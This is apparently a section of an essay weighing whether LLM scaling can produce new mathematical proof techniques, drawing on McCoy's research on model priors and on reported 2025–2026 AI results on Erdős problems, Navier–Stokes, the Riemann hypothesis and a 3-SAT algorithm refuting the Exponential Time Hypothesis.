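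A network stores a sentence as a long list of numbers. If it only added up the numbers for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", the total would be the same whichever animal was chasing the other. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs solve this problem by tying each word to a role, such as subject or object. They built an equation that does this explicitly and replaced the network's own numbers with its output. The network's behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit the numbers for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the other noun, and the network then behaved as if it had read about a clever lawyer. The method also worked for arithmetic, logic and computer code. McCoy compared the result to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a pattern only from a distance, according to Newsroom America's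 *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026).

An LLM that represents structure in this way can, in principle, apply a rule to material it has never seen. McCoy still thinks that ordinary networks are poor at learning from few examples and at going beyond the range of their training. In *Not-So-Strange Love*, McCoy (2026) described an experiment in which a network first trained on many invented languages that obeyed a linguistic theory. It then learned new syllable patterns from 100 examples, whereas a standard network needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that are impossible under the theory, but only with far more data.

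### From improbable text to new proofs

McCoy does not seem to have applied these findings to mathematical discovery in print, so the link to the motion given here is a reconstruction. A new proof technique is, almost by definition, absent from existing text, so a model trained on that text should give it a low probability. LLMs do worse when the right answer is improbable, so they should be worse at inventing techniques than at reusing old ones.

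McCoy's derivation makes the prior's influence more worrying for mathematics than for ciphers. A cipher has an exact solution procedure, and a good network can get the likelihood nearly right. Nobody has such a procedure for an open conjecture, so the likelihood identifies much less clearly which line of argument fits the problem, and the prior has more influence. The corresponding error would be a fluent, familiar-looking proof that doesn't work.

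But most lines of a new proof are ordinary mathematics, and unlike the words of a shuffled sentence, each may be quite likely given what comes before it. The improbable part may be a single unexpected definition, or the decision to borrow a tool from another field. *Embers* found the same bias when only one word was odd, so a model might still replace that one unexpected step with a familiar one. The researchers changed a single word in each ordinary sentence to an unlikely one, as in the "chanted" example, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the likelier version more often than the correct one. But the odd word always closely resembled the expected one in spelling, so it is unclear how far the result carries over to steps in a proof.

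Even if the *Embers* results carry over fully, they don't defeat the motion. *Embers* explicitly claims that some tasks are harder for LLMs than others, not that LLMs can't do them. Its only conclusion about scale is that bigger models may do better overall without fully escaping the influence of their training. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 on almost every task, with the same pattern of errors. The motion required a model to produce a new technique that mattered, not to be as good at new techniques as at old ones, and o1 got nearly half of even the least probable ciphers right.

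Reasoning training also weakens the argument's starting point. *Embers* concentrated on next-word prediction because it made up most of the models' training. Downes (2026), in *“Next-token predictor” is the wrong mental model for LLMs*, repeats the blogger Garrin McGoldrick's comparison of two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would make, while the other picks the move most likely to win and has learned partly from games it generated itself. McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor, and Downes thinks today's LLMs are more like it. McCoy's method allows for this, since McCoy and colleagues wrote that a complete analysis must include every kind of training a system has had. They regarded o1's better scores as what their approach would predict.

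However, reinforcement learning can only reward attempts that the model makes. A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, so a program can try them all, but the next line of a proof could be almost anything. If the right idea has almost no chance of appearing after pre-training, the model may never produce it, and reinforcement learning would then have no chance to reward it.

Running code solves the cipher problem almost entirely, since a few lines of Python can shift letters back by two whatever the sentence. McCoy and his colleagues noticed that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it could run code, and they suggested that code might help o1 too. They also thought the improvement supported their case, because they had argued that different tasks should be hard for a next-word predictor and a Python program. Code helps less with finding a new proof technique. It can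 test a guess on millions of cases or search for a counterexample, but the model still has to come up with the guess.

A better reply is to let the model try many times and have a proof checker such as Lean reject the failures. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and about 3/p attempts give a 95 per cent chance. With this method, a harder problem is often just more expensive to solve. An idea that turns up once in a thousand attempts needs about 3,000 attempts, which a large company can easily afford.

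The number of attempts needed rises quickly if a proof requires several unlikely ideas. Three ideas that each appear once in a hundred attempts will appear together once in a million. If the checker can confirm each one separately, the model needs only about 300 attempts on average. But a checker can only confirm that an intermediate result is true, and most true results don't help prove the conjecture. The attempts are also not really independent, because the same prior influences all of them. A model biased toward "changed" over "chanted" may keep that bias from one attempt to the next.

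The main question is therefore how large p is, and the cipher experiments can't measure that for research mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in one shot in May 2026. For that problem, at least, p was probably far higher than one in a million.

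## What AI mathematics has shown since the debate

For more than a year after the debate, AI solved no famous conjecture, and some of its apparent discoveries had already been published. The solutions to Erdős problems that Bubeck announced in October 2025 came from existing papers. On Christmas morning that year, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that an LLM had solved Erdős Problem 333 on its own. A few hours later, another user of the Erdős website pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

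Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that on 4 January 2026, Barreto and his friend Liam Price got GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, a question about when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier proof. They had noticed that the model made little progress when told that the answer was unknown, so they wrote prompts that made problems sound easier. McCoy's approach suggests a possible reason, which is that in ordinary text a solution rarely follows the statement that a problem is open.

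Success was still rare. A team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems marked as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of 353 problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Few reports include failures, as these two do. Terence Tao described the overall record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

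The same article describes how much Ernest Ryu had to contribute when he used ChatGPT on an open problem in October 2025. The problem concerned a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, which Yurii Nesterov invented in 1983. The method moves downhill in steps and takes bigger steps if the previous ones were big. This saves time but risks overshooting, and for 42 years nobody could prove that the method always settles at a lowest point instead of swinging around it forever.

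ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs. Some of the steps before each error were correct and useful, so he kept those, fed them back and asked again. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours over three days, and the full result a few days later. The problem was much less important than a major conjecture. Ryu said he knew ten people who would very much appreciate a solution, and he thought the result good enough for a top optimisation journal but not especially creative.

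### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, AI disproved a well-known conjecture for the first time. The conjecture concerns the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a set of a given size can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 Erdős showed that a grid with a smaller, carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, because points several squares apart can then be one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

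OpenAI's researchers asked an internal LLM, trained for general reasoning, whether Erdős was right. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model wrote hundreds of pages and found a counterexample. It constructed a very symmetrical lattice in a higher-dimensional space, with many pairs of points the same distance apart, and worked out how to flatten the lattice onto the plane.

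People chose the problem, checked the argument and wrote a clearer version. The outside mathematicians saw only an edited record of the model's reasoning. One of them, Will Sawin, soon improved on the model's construction.

The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. But Bubeck, who by then led OpenAI's work in mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". It had applied existing tools from algebraic number theory to a geometry problem. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought the experts who studied the answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Most people who worked on the problem had instead tried to prove Erdős right. Wood and others recognised very similar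 ideas in earlier papers that the model hadn't credited.

The method seems more novel if judged by whether other mathematicians use it. Soon afterwards, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. But the motion required a problem comparable to P versus NP, and the unit distance problem was not in that class.

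### Navier–Stokes

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem was to determine whether a smoothly flowing fluid that obeys them can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite at some point, which cannot happen in a real fluid. The model proved that it can, and OpenAI verified the proof in Lean. The problem clearly met the condition that it be major.

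Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* traces the method behind the model's proof to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed an approach called forcing. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just used a similar method on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method, but Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the company. The dispute leaves it unclear how much guidance the model had, but on either account its proof extended a human technique.

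Bubeck also said that the model had solved the Euler problem independently, using a totally different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. If so, its Euler proof may be more original than its proof of the more famous result.

Another difficulty in judging the novelty of the Navier–Stokes proof is that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in a paper described by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The theorem is correct, but mathematicians who read the written proof may be assessing different ideas from those the computer checked.

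### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is a conjecture about how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of this number is off by no more than about 1.1 million. The size of the error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle, at ½.

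On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which the zeros need only stay a fixed distance from the edges of the strip. Mathematicians had expected even this to require new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof didn't need them. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

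On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. He had found it with Claude. The maintainers of Lean's mathematical library certified the proof the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of volunteers had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

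Alpöge contributed far more than a prompt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. The timeline starts with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October, so part of the starting point came from another company's AI. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

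The proof is based on Stepanov's argument for a related problem about polynomials instead of whole numbers. To limit how many solutions an equation has, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has N different zeros and each counts m times, N is at most D/m, so a higher m gives a tighter limit. Finding repeated zeros involves differentiating the polynomial, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

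Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, which convert one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in a chain imitates some multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain whose length is the square root of the range of numbers under study, so for numbers up to a trillion it would have about a million lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

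*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the rest of the argument. The chains of lifts and established tools from several parts of number theory put an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. Analysis then shows that a zero to the right of the middle line would violate that limit. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there can't be any on the left either.

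This is the best candidate so far for a new proof technique from a model, but it's too early to say how new it is. Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The long chain of lifts might count as either. But the number theorist Filippo Nuccio noted how much of the argument draws on the last 50 years of number theory, which would fit a very large recombination of existing work.

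Mathematicians need a readable version to settle this. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. But *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page explanation in working draft, still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. For now, the situation is close to the one Bubeck imagined in 2023, when he asked whether anyone would be satisfied with a Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that nobody understood.

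### The motion's own example

P versus NP is still open, but in October 2026 AI refuted a stronger conjecture about the same kind of problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition involves at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false values to try. 3-SAT matters so much because, as the survey *Satisfiability Algorithms for Restricted Circuit Classes* explains, Cook and Levin proved that it is NP-complete, which means that a quick algorithm for 3-SAT would provide one for every problem in NP.

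Some methods are much faster than trying every combination. As of August 2026, the fastest known took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. For 100 variables, this reduces the work from about 10³⁰ steps to about 420 billion. But 1.307ⁿ equals 2 to the power 0.386n, so the exponent still grows in proportion to n. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), better algorithms might reduce the 0.386, but never below some fixed number greater than zero. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, called exponential difficulty of this kind a reasonable conjecture, stronger than P ≠ NP.

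Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it. The notation o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n, so that dividing it by n gives a number that shrinks towards zero. To prove P = NP, however, an algorithm would have to run in a fixed power of n, such as n³. Written as a power of 2, n³ has an exponent of only 3 log₂ n, and there is a great deal of room between log n and n. The function 2 to the power √n, which is only an illustration and not the new algorithm's running time, falls in that gap:

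| Number of steps | 100 variables | 10,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |
| 1.307ⁿ | about 4 × 10¹¹ | about 10¹¹⁶³ |
| 2 to the power √n | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ |
| n³ | 1 million | 1 trillion |

An algorithm with the third running time would refute ETH, but it would leave P versus NP unresolved, because its running time would eventually exceed any fixed power of n as n grows. The refutation also doesn't supply the sort of technique the motion referred to, since it requires only one algorithm, while a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every fast algorithm.

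The result is more impressive as a test of what a model can do alone. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. An OpenAI model reached a similar result independently, and people posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic's references include work on tensors and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, which suggests that the model combined tools from distant fields. Complexity theorists will have to decide, as they use the approach, whether it amounts to a new technique.

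OpenAI's algorithm has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version performs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the about 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

By late November, traders on prediction markets put the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 at more than 50 per cent, up from 5 per cent a week earlier. Mowshowitz thought the jump was an overreaction but that the earlier price had been too low.

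### Whether this was the scaling of 2024

On OpenAI's podcast in April 2026, Bubeck called the debate's focus on scaling alone "a wrong framing", because the company's progress had also come from new research. As an OpenAI employee, he was in a good position to know. His remark is more credible because it weakens his own side of the motion, although it also makes his employer's researchers look more important.

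From what the companies have disclosed, the systems behind the major results look a lot like extensions of o1. The unit distance model was an LLM trained in general reasoning, and its users asked it a fairly simple question. Most of OpenAI's 377 October results came from a single prompt each, according to Konstantin Kakaes's reporting, as summarised by Torres. Claude wrote 14 million tokens on 3-SAT, enough to fill about a hundred novels, but OpenAI had also trained o1 to write at length before answering.

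Some of the lesser results depended on more than an LLM. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, Gemini writes computer programs and a genetic algorithm repeatedly varies and selects them. In early 2025, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known answers to 23 of 67 problems. Later that year, during a search for something else, it led five mathematicians to a structure that people had overlooked for 50 years in the ways of reordering a list. Opponents of the motion could fairly say that the evolutionary search was an addition to LLM scaling, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the proofs of the famous conjectures relied on such a search.

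If "current LLM scaling methodology" meant only pre-training, these results don't support the motion, because the models almost certainly had extensive reinforcement learning as well. If it included the methods behind o1, the results support the motion much better. But the accounts of the proofs don't give the models' size, their training data or how the companies rewarded good mathematics, so outsiders can't separate the effect of more computing power from the effect of new ideas. The research Bubeck mentioned could be a better way to grade proofs during training, which most people would accept as a refinement of the 2024 methods. It could also be a change as large as the one from GPT-4 to o1, in which case the 2024 methods would not have been sufficient.
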